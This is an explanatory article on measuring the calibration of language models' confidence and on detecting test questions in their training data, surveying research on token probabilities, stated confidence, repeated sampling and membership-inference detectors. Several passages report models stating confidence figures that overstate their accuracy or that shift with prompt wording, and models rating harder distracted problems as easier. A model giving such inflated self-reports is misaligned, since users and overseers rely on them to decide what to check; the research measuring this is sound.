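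A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence figures are useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can achieve an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help anyone find the wrong ones. Researchers therefore often report a third figure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

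### What token probabilities showed about earlier models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. With letter scoring, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

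For questions without listed options, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether that answer was true or false. The probability it assigned to "true" served as its confidence. Without worked examples, this probability was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer tasks the model judged better when it also saw several other answers it had generated.

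These were base models. A version that Anthropic trained further with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Only someone who has the probabilities can apply this correction, which turns a 99% probability on one of two options into about 86%.

OpenAI reported a similar decline when it released GPT-4 in 2023. On part of MMLU, the ECE was 0.007 before and 0.074 after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options for each question, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used only the chosen option, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

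A model can remain well calibrated after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that a Mistral base model and a version of it trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers. Preference training, unlike training on examples, doesn't reward a model for matching the frequencies in its data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage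 confident guessing.

Researchers outside the companies can run such comparisons only on open-weight models. Repeating OpenAI's test on GPT-6 Astra would require token probabilities from before and after post-training, and customers get neither.

### How reasoning changes the probability

For a model that reasons first, the probability of an answer is a sum over every reasoning trace the model might write:

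$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* a trace and *a* the answer. The log-probability of the answer token corresponds only to the last factor, for the single trace the model wrote. In the earlier example, where the model's reasoning favours option B in 70% of attempts, this factor is 0.99 when the trace favours B, while the sum is 0.696. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible traces of just 1,000 tokens.

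Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect on open-weight models that take images as well as text. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images:

| Confidence measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
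|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy rose from about 64% without reasoning to about 80% for the version trained to reason, but the answer's token probability became almost useless for finding errors. It lost less of its usefulness on a test of expert-level questions, where the score fell from 0.450 to 0.357.

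Welch and colleagues propose that the trace usually reaches an answer before the model writes it in the reply. The final tokens then mostly repeat what the text already contains, so their probability is high whether the conclusion is right or wrong. To test this, they blanked out every mention of the final answer in 3,900 traces that contained it and recalculated the answer's probability. The probability's ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210.

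Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found similarly extreme probabilities when a model judges a finished solution. Three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems, then read each of their solutions and answered YES or NO to whether it was correct. Gulati and Wunder measured confidence as the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Across the six combinations of model and test, 68% to 96% of these confidence values were within 0.02 of zero or one.

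Gulati and Wunder also checked how much a commercial API's limit of 20 log-probabilities would matter. The limit changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001, because YES and NO were nearly always among the 20 most likely tokens. In the worst case, both were missing for seven of 4,883 answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, a list of 20 is therefore practically as good as the full distribution, though the study measured only ranking, not calibration, and did not try a limit of five.

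Losing the list altogether is much worse. Although most of the probabilities were close to zero or one, the small differences between them still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's probability of YES gave an AUROC of 0.873, while its written verdict alone, which is all a text-only API would return, gave 0.582.

Log-probabilities for the hidden reasoning trace might not help much. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) had a small open-weight reasoning model attempt 500 mathematics problems 16 times each and tested a popular score based on the least confident stretch of each trace. The score mostly reflected the trace's length and carried no information about correctness once Mallappa accounted for length. A customer can get nearly the same information from the count of reasoning tokens on the bill.

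### Estimating confidence by repeated sampling

Asking the same question many times samples from the whole sum, because each attempt has its own trace. The standard error of the resulting estimate depends on the answer's true probability *p* and the number of samples *n*:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Estimating a probability of 0.9 from 100 samples gives a standard error of 0.03, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

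The cost grows quickly when the model reasons. A test with 1,000 questions, 100 samples per question and 3,000 tokens per sample would use 300 million tokens, which would cost $3,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. For the same test, reading log-probabilities from a model that doesn't reason would take 1,000 short calls.

Estimating confidence from fewer samples can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer to each question a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. With ten samples per question, the chosen answer comes up all ten times on 35% of the questions. The researcher would record 100% confidence on those questions, but only 90% of the answers would be right. On another 19% of the questions, the answer comes up eight times, so the researcher would record 80% confidence and the model would look underconfident. If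 each possible count has its own bin, the measured expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.07 when the true value is zero, which is nearly as large as the error OpenAI reported for GPT-4 after post-training. With 100 samples per question, the measured ECE falls to about 0.02.

Sampling noise affects the Brier score less. It adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average, which in this example raises the score from 0.090 to 0.099 with ten samples. The researcher can estimate this amount and subtract it. A researcher with a limited budget is therefore better off reporting the Brier score and spending the money on more questions rather than more samples per question.

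A few samples are often enough to rank answers. Welch and colleagues used ten, and agreement among the answers was the best of their measures on most tests when the model reasoned. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which selects a model's most confident traces and grades their quality, obtained similar rankings from answer agreement and from token probabilities, with a correlation of 0.80.

But agreement measures how consistently a model answers, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the passage lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the consistency score across five attempts fell only from 0.878 to 0.869. Akimitsu set the temperature to zero, which suppresses variation, so ordinary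 sampling might have revealed more uncertainty. Reasoning models did give less consistent answers when they were wrong, while models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Open-ended answers must first be grouped by meaning, because "Washington" and "George Washington" should count as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups sampled answers this way and finds that even base models with under a billion parameters are well calibrated over the groups. Both post-training and reasoning can break this calibration. The paper's theory is that calibration depends on whether the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed, and reasoning makes that harder. Even a perfect estimate of the sum might therefore be a poor guide to whether a reasoning model is right.

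### Asking the model for a number

The cheapest substitute for log-probabilities is verbalized confidence, where the user prompts the model to rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100. This takes one call and works with every API.

The early evidence was mixed. Tian and colleagues (2023) and others found that asking a model for its confidence could produce meaningful figures. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models often overstated their confidence, although calibration tended to improve in more capable models. Later work found that the stated figures cluster on a few round numbers, which limits how well they separate good answers from bad ones.

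Hsiao argues that this evidence is out of date for the leading commercial models. The September 2026 study covers 18 models acting as judges of other text. In its main calibration test, ten commercial models decided whether 2,700 claims were supported by a source document. The basic prompt asked for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and described what each range meant. The full prompt added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding.

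In Hsiao's plot for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calibration error falls from 8.9% to 3.8%. The main results give 9.1% and 3.3% for the same model, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. The table shows the main results for all ten models. Its last column gives the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

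| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, full prompt | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
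| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

Calibration improved for every model. Under the full prompt, the five older models became slightly less accurate, while four of the five newer ones became slightly more accurate. Hsiao concludes that newer models can follow the full prompt without losing accuracy.

The table doesn't show that newer models are better calibrated. Under the full prompt, the average calibration error is 6.7% for the older group and 7.9% for the newer one. Sonnet 4.5, the example in Hsiao's plot, has the lowest error of the ten models, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, has more than twice that error.

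Hsiao also compared stated confidence with *G-Eval*, which averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The comparison covers only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because the Claude and newer Gemini models return no log-probabilities. The models rated summaries on three qualities. Hsiao measured how well their scores agreed with experts' ratings, and how much that agreement fell on subjective qualities, where the experts disagreed. The drop was smaller with *G-Eval* for the two older models and with stated confidence for the two newer ones.

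The comparison is weak evidence for a general claim because it includes only two models in each group, all from one company. It also measures agreement with human ratings, not calibration error. It supports using stated confidence to grade summaries with recent OpenAI models, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

### Stated confidence in 2026 models

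ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a specific word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

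Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did slightly worse at high effort, scoring 0.121.

On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which suggests that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

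Calibration errors are much larger on harder reasoning tasks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. On logic problems, GPT-5.4's ECE before solving was 0.483. Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterward, while its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Solving the problems made Sonnet 4.6's confidence less accurate, although on other tasks it often helped. Both models did better on trivia questions.

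By comparison, Hsiao measured calibration errors of 0.127 for GPT-5.4 and 0.102 for Sonnet 4.6 when the models checked claims against documents with the basic prompt. The two studies use different prompts and may sort answers into bins differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. The task seems to matter more than the choice of model, so calibration error on one kind of task is a poor predictor of calibration error on another.

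Average calibration error can also differ from the error at the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to rely on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence on a scale with a top level of 5. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall ECE of 0.12, but at level 5, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was still 0.12. A user who accepted only answers rated 5 would be fairly safe with GPT-5.2 on this task, but not with Gemini 3.1. Gemini 3, the second most accurate model in the test, had an overall ECE of 0.27.

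These four studies don't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. Their results show no steady improvement from one generation to the next, so they are little basis for guessing how well calibrated the newest models are.

### Stated confidence and internal uncertainty

A researcher can test a model's stated confidence against an answer key. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the figure is useful for that task, however the model produced it. With enough marked answers, the researcher can also correct the figure. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the researcher can read 90% as 75%.

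This correction fails when a model gives nearly the same confidence figure every time. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small open-weight reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidence figures were below 50%, though the models were often wrong. They then trained one of the models with a reward for good calibration. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had mostly moved between a few high figures instead of learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Such training can reinforce only figures the model already produces, and this model almost never produced low ones. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

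Good calibration also doesn't prove that the stated figure reflects the model's internal uncertainty. Hsiao's warning about past overconfidence contained no information about the claim in question, yet on its own it lowered calibration error by an average of 4.5 percentage points in the older models and 3.6 in the newer ones. The models probably gave lower numbers because the warning implied that they should. More careful checking is a less likely explanation, because Hsiao's instruction to argue both sides, which forces such checking, had almost no effect on calibration error when used alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues likewise caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

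A model's self-reports can become more optimistic as its accuracy falls. In Akimitsu's experiment, models rated problems with an added irrelevant passage as easier than the originals, but answered them correctly 12.3 percentage points less often. The models rated difficulty rather than confidence in their answers, though a user might rely on either to decide what to check.

Hsiao cites 2026 research on open-weight models which suggests that a model's stated confidence draws on internal information and reflects a richer assessment of the answer than its token probabilities do. Hsiao could not test this on commercial models because the test requires access to their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

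Token probabilities don't capture all the information inside a model. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on models' activations and used it to choose the 5% of answers most in need of review. For Gemma 3 12B on school mathematics, those answers included 48.7% of all the errors, compared with 26.3% when they chose by the probability of YES. But the classifier needed thousands of marked answers, and it did worse than the token probability in five of six cases on a different mathematics test and set-up.

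Customers of a closed model can still check whether its stated confidence matches how often it repeats an answer. If the model states 95% confidence but gives the same answer in only 60 of 100 attempts, the figure overstates its consistency. A close match is harder to interpret, because a model can repeat the same mistake with high confidence each time.

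## Detecting test questions in a model's training data

Accuracy and calibration figures predict how a model will do on new questions only if the model did not train on the test. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on web text and people post test questions online.

A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by training Qwen2.5 7B on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The model averaged 38.4% on six tests of mathematics and science when the training material left out the test questions, and 47.2% when it included half of them.

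Exposure doesn't always raise a score this much. When the same group introduced the test questions only during a short run of reinforcement learning, the average score was 39.7%, compared with 40.5% after reinforcement learning on clean questions. Earlier research found that a single copy of a test in the pretraining data barely affects the result. A test can therefore be in the training data without inflating the score much, and most detectors check only whether it was there.

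Developers can search their own training data for word sequences from the test. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), a study of small models, uses matching three-word sequences to confirm that the planted test questions are in the training set. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour, which researchers call membership inference.

### Perplexity, compression and Min-K% Prob

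The simplest detector is perplexity. Pretraining raises the probability of each token in the training text, so a text with unusually low perplexity may have been part of it. For a text *x* of *N* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb from the air during photosynthesis", and pretend that each word is one token and that a start marker comes before the first. A model might give these log-probabilities:

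| Which | gas | do | plants | absorb | from | the | air | during | photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −6.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

They add up to −15.0, an average of −1.5 per token, so the perplexity is *e*^1.5, or about 4.5.

Perplexity is also low for predictable text, whether or not the model has seen it. To correct for this, Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021 dividing the logarithm of the perplexity by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive text the most. Suppose a passage of ordinary prose has a log-perplexity of 1.5 and compresses to 150 bytes, a ratio of 0.010. A repetitive list of the same length has a log-perplexity of 0.6 and compresses to 40 bytes, a ratio of 0.015. The list has the lower perplexity, but the prose has the lower ratio and so is flagged as the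 likelier training text.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, look only at a text's least likely tokens. They reason that an unseen text will usually contain a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is the average log-probability of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

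$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } K\%}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *E* is the number of tokens in that group. They tried several values of K on a separate set of texts and settled on 20%. In the ten-token example, the lowest 20% are "gas" at −6.0 and "Which" at −3.0, so the score is −4.5. Another ten-token question could have the same perplexity of 4.5 but more even log-probabilities, the lowest being −2.6 and −2.2. Its score would be −2.4, so it is more likely than the first to have been in the training data.

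All three methods produce only a score, so the tester still needs texts known to be in or out of the training data to set a threshold.

### Testing for a preferred order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on the order of a dataset's questions. That order is arbitrary in most datasets, so a model that has never seen the dataset should not tend to give the published order a higher log-probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the dataset file may have memorized which question follows which, and would then give the published order a higher log-probability.

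The tester joins the questions into one long text, records its log-probability, and repeats this for *m* random shuffles. The p-value is the chance of the published order ranking at least this high if the model had never seen the dataset:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score higher than the published order}}{m + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders, and without contamination the published one is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth. If three shuffles score higher, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If none does, it is 0.01, the lowest p-value 99 shuffles can give, however far the published order outscores the rest. A p-value of one in a million would take at least 999,999 shuffles.

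Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting the dataset into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 questions, and shuffling within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero. A small but consistent difference can produce a tiny p-value with only 50 shuffles per block.

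To find out how many copies of a test set the test needs, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test missed all three that appeared once and caught every one that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of about 2 in 100 billion or lower. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

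On public models such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the test found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was for Mistral on a set of easy science questions (p = 0.001), which Oren and colleagues consider borderline because they ran many tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation, applied the method to several 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination in all but one.

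The guarantee depends on the published order being arbitrary. If a dataset keeps all its questions about one passage together, any model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. XQuAD, one of the datasets that *MEGAVERSE* flagged, has several questions on each passage, so its low p-values could come from this grouping rather than from models having trained on it. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 parts of MMLU for a similar reason, after the test flagged them on models that could not have trained on them. They recommend that people who publish new benchmarks shuffle the questions first and say that they did.

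### Why output log-probabilities are not enough

These four detectors score text that the tester supplies, so they need log-probabilities for the prompt rather than the output. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a refinement called Min-K%++ also needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position.

A customer with a top-k list could try to rebuild the missing log-probabilities one token at a time, for example by sending "Which gas do" and looking for "plants" among the 20 most likely next tokens. But a chat model may reply to the fragment instead of continuing it, and the list leaves out the unlikely tokens that Min-K% Prob uses. Each token also takes a separate call, so a block-by-block ordering test on 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each, with 50 shuffles, would take about 5.1 million calls.

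Researchers could once run these tests on a leading commercial model, but nobody outside OpenAI can run them on GPT-6 Astra. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to look for copyrighted books in the training data of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. They tested 100 excerpts from each of 100 books in a collection known to circulate as training data. The method flagged more than half of the excerpts for nearly 90 of the books.

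### How well the detectors worked

How much researchers have lost depends on how well the detectors worked. Detectors are usually judged by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for confidence figures. It shows how well a detector's scores separate training texts from unseen ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On five open models, Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% Prob and 0.67 for perplexity.

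Their training texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and their unseen texts were articles about events from 2023 onwards. A detector can do well on such a benchmark by noticing that the newer articles mention unfamiliar names and events. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They first compared training articles with unseen articles from the same period, then replaced the unseen ones with articles from August 2023 or later. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

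| Detector | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Compression ratio | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Comparison with a second model's perplexity | 0.579 | 0.796 |

With the dates matched, the first three detectors were barely better than guessing. Results were similar for most other kinds of text, and code was the main exception. Duan and colleagues could not recreate the original experiments exactly, so they do not attribute all of the earlier success to dates.

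They offer two reasons for the poor results. Developers usually train on each document only about once, among billions of others, so any single document has little effect on the model. Unseen text also overlaps heavily with training text. In an average unseen Wikipedia article, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appear in the training data.

Small edits defeat the detectors too. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones. They used a perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts, and it flagged less than 3% of the edited training texts. A test question that someone has reworded on a forum would probably also go undetected, although it could still help the model on the test.

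*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a "blind" classifier as a control against misleading benchmarks. The classifier works only from the texts and never queries the model. If it can separate training texts from those the model wasn't trained on, a detector's success on the same texts may have nothing to do with memorization.

Stronger detectors exist, but they take far more work. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) trained many comparison models with up to a billion parameters to learn how much a text's probability changes when it is in the training data. The attack worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

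Pooling many texts is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, agree that many earlier successes came from flawed set-ups, but show that detection can work on collections of documents. A benchmark is such a collection. If a detector has an AUC of only 0.55 on single questions, and its scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average scores of 1,000 training questions and 1,000 comparable unseen ones differ by about four standard errors. Truly comparable unseen questions are hard to find, however.

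The loss of prompt log-probabilities therefore makes little difference to detecting single questions in pretraining data, which these methods could hardly do anyway. It matters more for detecting whole datasets, because the ordering test was the only one of the four with a known rate of false alarms, and no text-only method offers the same guarantee.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

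The reinforcement learning used in modern post-training weakens these detectors further. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers, directly raise the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model wrote itself, so it does not directly raise the probability of a reference solution.

Dai and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2 7B on 64 problems from MATH-500 and held back another 64. After two passes of fine-tuning, the perplexity detector's AUC rose from 0.491 to 0.908. After a matching amount of reinforcement learning, it was 0.494.

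The model's accuracy did change. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 14.1% of its attempts at the problems it would later train on and 13.2% of its attempts at the others. Afterwards, those rates were 17.0% and 8.8%. The sample is small, and the gap of 8.2 points could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16, but comparing accuracy revealed a difference that comparing perplexity did not.

Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier contamination. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on test questions, the perplexity detector had an average AUC of 0.755. A short run of reinforcement learning on clean questions cut this to 0.613, and a longer one brought it close to chance. The inflated scores largely remained. After the short run, the contaminated model still averaged 45.6% on the six tests, about five points more than a model trained on clean data at both stages.

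They trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of these training algorithms that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, training lowered the AUC by only about two points. A developer could therefore hide contamination unintentionally by following a standard training recipe.

They then contaminated four models that could already reason, as a final training step. The table shows their average accuracy before and after, and how well the perplexity detector worked:

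| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.60 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.55 |

The detector did slightly better on the two models that gained most, but it was still far from reliable even with a gain of nearly 12 points. Training on the test questions had also made the models more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so seen and unseen questions looked alike.

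In these experiments, the detectors scored solutions that the model had written, because an outsider doesn't have the reasoning that the developer trained on. Output log-probabilities are enough to score these solutions, but only if they cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Commercial APIs hide the reasoning, so this method doesn't work with them either.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Critique, a detector for this stage. The model solves a problem, then receives its solution with an instruction to solve the problem differently. The detector compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two solutions. A close match suggests that training has fixed the model on one way of solving the problem. Using the three most likely tokens at each position worked almost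 as well as using 50, so a customer could in principle run the detector on a commercial model that returns log-probabilities for a few tokens at each position and writes its reasoning in the visible answer.

Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while older detectors were mostly near chance. But in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) followed the same set-up with Qwen2.5 7B and two kinds of logic puzzle, and measured AUCs of only 0.53 and 0.49. Tao and colleagues had reported 0.66 and 0.67.

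### Asking the model to reproduce the test

Without log-probabilities, the most direct check is to give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A long match is strong evidence that the model saw the passage in training. If a model that had never seen the passage gave each correct token a probability of 50%, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row about once in 10^15 attempts. But the passage may have come from a news article that quoted the test, so a match doesn't show that the model trained on the whole test or that its score is too high.

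A failed completion proves very little, because models do not memorize most training text well enough to reproduce it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open base models the first 50 tokens of each document and compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the original. They scored whole datasets rather than single documents. The AUC averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.83 across models. The method worked mainly on text with a fixed, repetitive form, such as code.

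Refusals weaken a negative result further. Providers train commercial models not to recite copyrighted text and may block such replies with a filter. When a model doesn't reproduce a passage, a customer can't tell whether it has never seen the passage or has memorized it but been prevented from reciting it.

Another check is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and have the model fill it in. The hidden option is a wrong one because a capable model could work out the right answer. Deng and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced the exact missing option in 52% and 57% of MMLU questions. These rates are high for free text, but some options are easy to guess. If three options are 10, 20 and 40, a model might supply 30 without having seen the question. Results from a reasoning model are harder to interpret, because it can consider what a typical question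 writer would include, and the customer can't read the trace to see whether it recalled the option or deduced it.

In a third method, the tester shows the model an original passage among paraphrases and asks which is the original. With three paraphrases, a model that guesses will be right 25% of the time. Duarte and colleagues, who developed a version called DE-COP in 2024, reported an average accuracy of 72% in identifying books that closed models had trained on. The model doesn't have to recite anything, so refusals are less of a problem. But it may pick out the original without having seen it before, by recognizing that a human wrote it and a machine wrote the rest. The tester therefore needs a control group of passages published after the model's training ended, which brings back the problem of comparing old and new text. Lau and colleagues add that models can fail such tests because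 they handle the question format badly, which looks the same as not having seen the text.

### Looking for indirect signs in the output

Lau and colleagues developed a text-only detector that uses neither recitation nor multiple-choice questions. It prompts the model for the next token at selected points in a document, first with only the preceding text and then with excerpts from similar documents in the same dataset added before it. The excerpts tend to help the model predict tokens in unseen text but interfere with its predictions in memorized text. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one example, a patent document from the training data, the excerpts corrected two predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, for a score of 0.85. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and made one wrong, for a score of 0.09.

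Only about 10% of positions change at all, so the method concentrates on words that the document shares with the excerpts. With 16 positions in each of 100 documents, an audit takes at most 3,200 calls. On the 11 base models, it did better than most of the detectors that use log-probabilities:

| Detector | Needs log-probabilities | AUC for whole datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes | 0.585 |
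| Min-K% Prob | Yes | 0.599 |
| Compression ratio | Yes | 0.759 |
| CoDeC, which also compares predictions with and without excerpts | Yes | 0.961 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | No | 0.952 |

The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so some of this success may reflect the age of the text. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that age would not easily explain why helpful excerpts made predictions worse.

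The method did not work on commercial models. It relies on prefill, a feature that lets the customer write the start of the model's reply. Some providers have withdrawn prefill for newer models. Even with prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually answered as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as ones from 2026. MMLU has been public since 2020, but it scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. This is more likely a failure of the method than a sign of clean training data. Capable models predict familiar text so well that the excerpts rarely change their predictions.

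Another group of methods measures how much a model's replies to the same question vary. An early version, CDD, counts the edits needed to turn one reply into another and treats very similar replies as a sign of memorization. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, which tends to narrow a model's solutions to a few patterns, especially on problems it trained on. They measure the distance from each reply to the one most like it, then average the smallest of these distances. For example, if the distances for five replies are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, the average of the smallest three is 0.23. A low average suggests that the model has trained on the problem.

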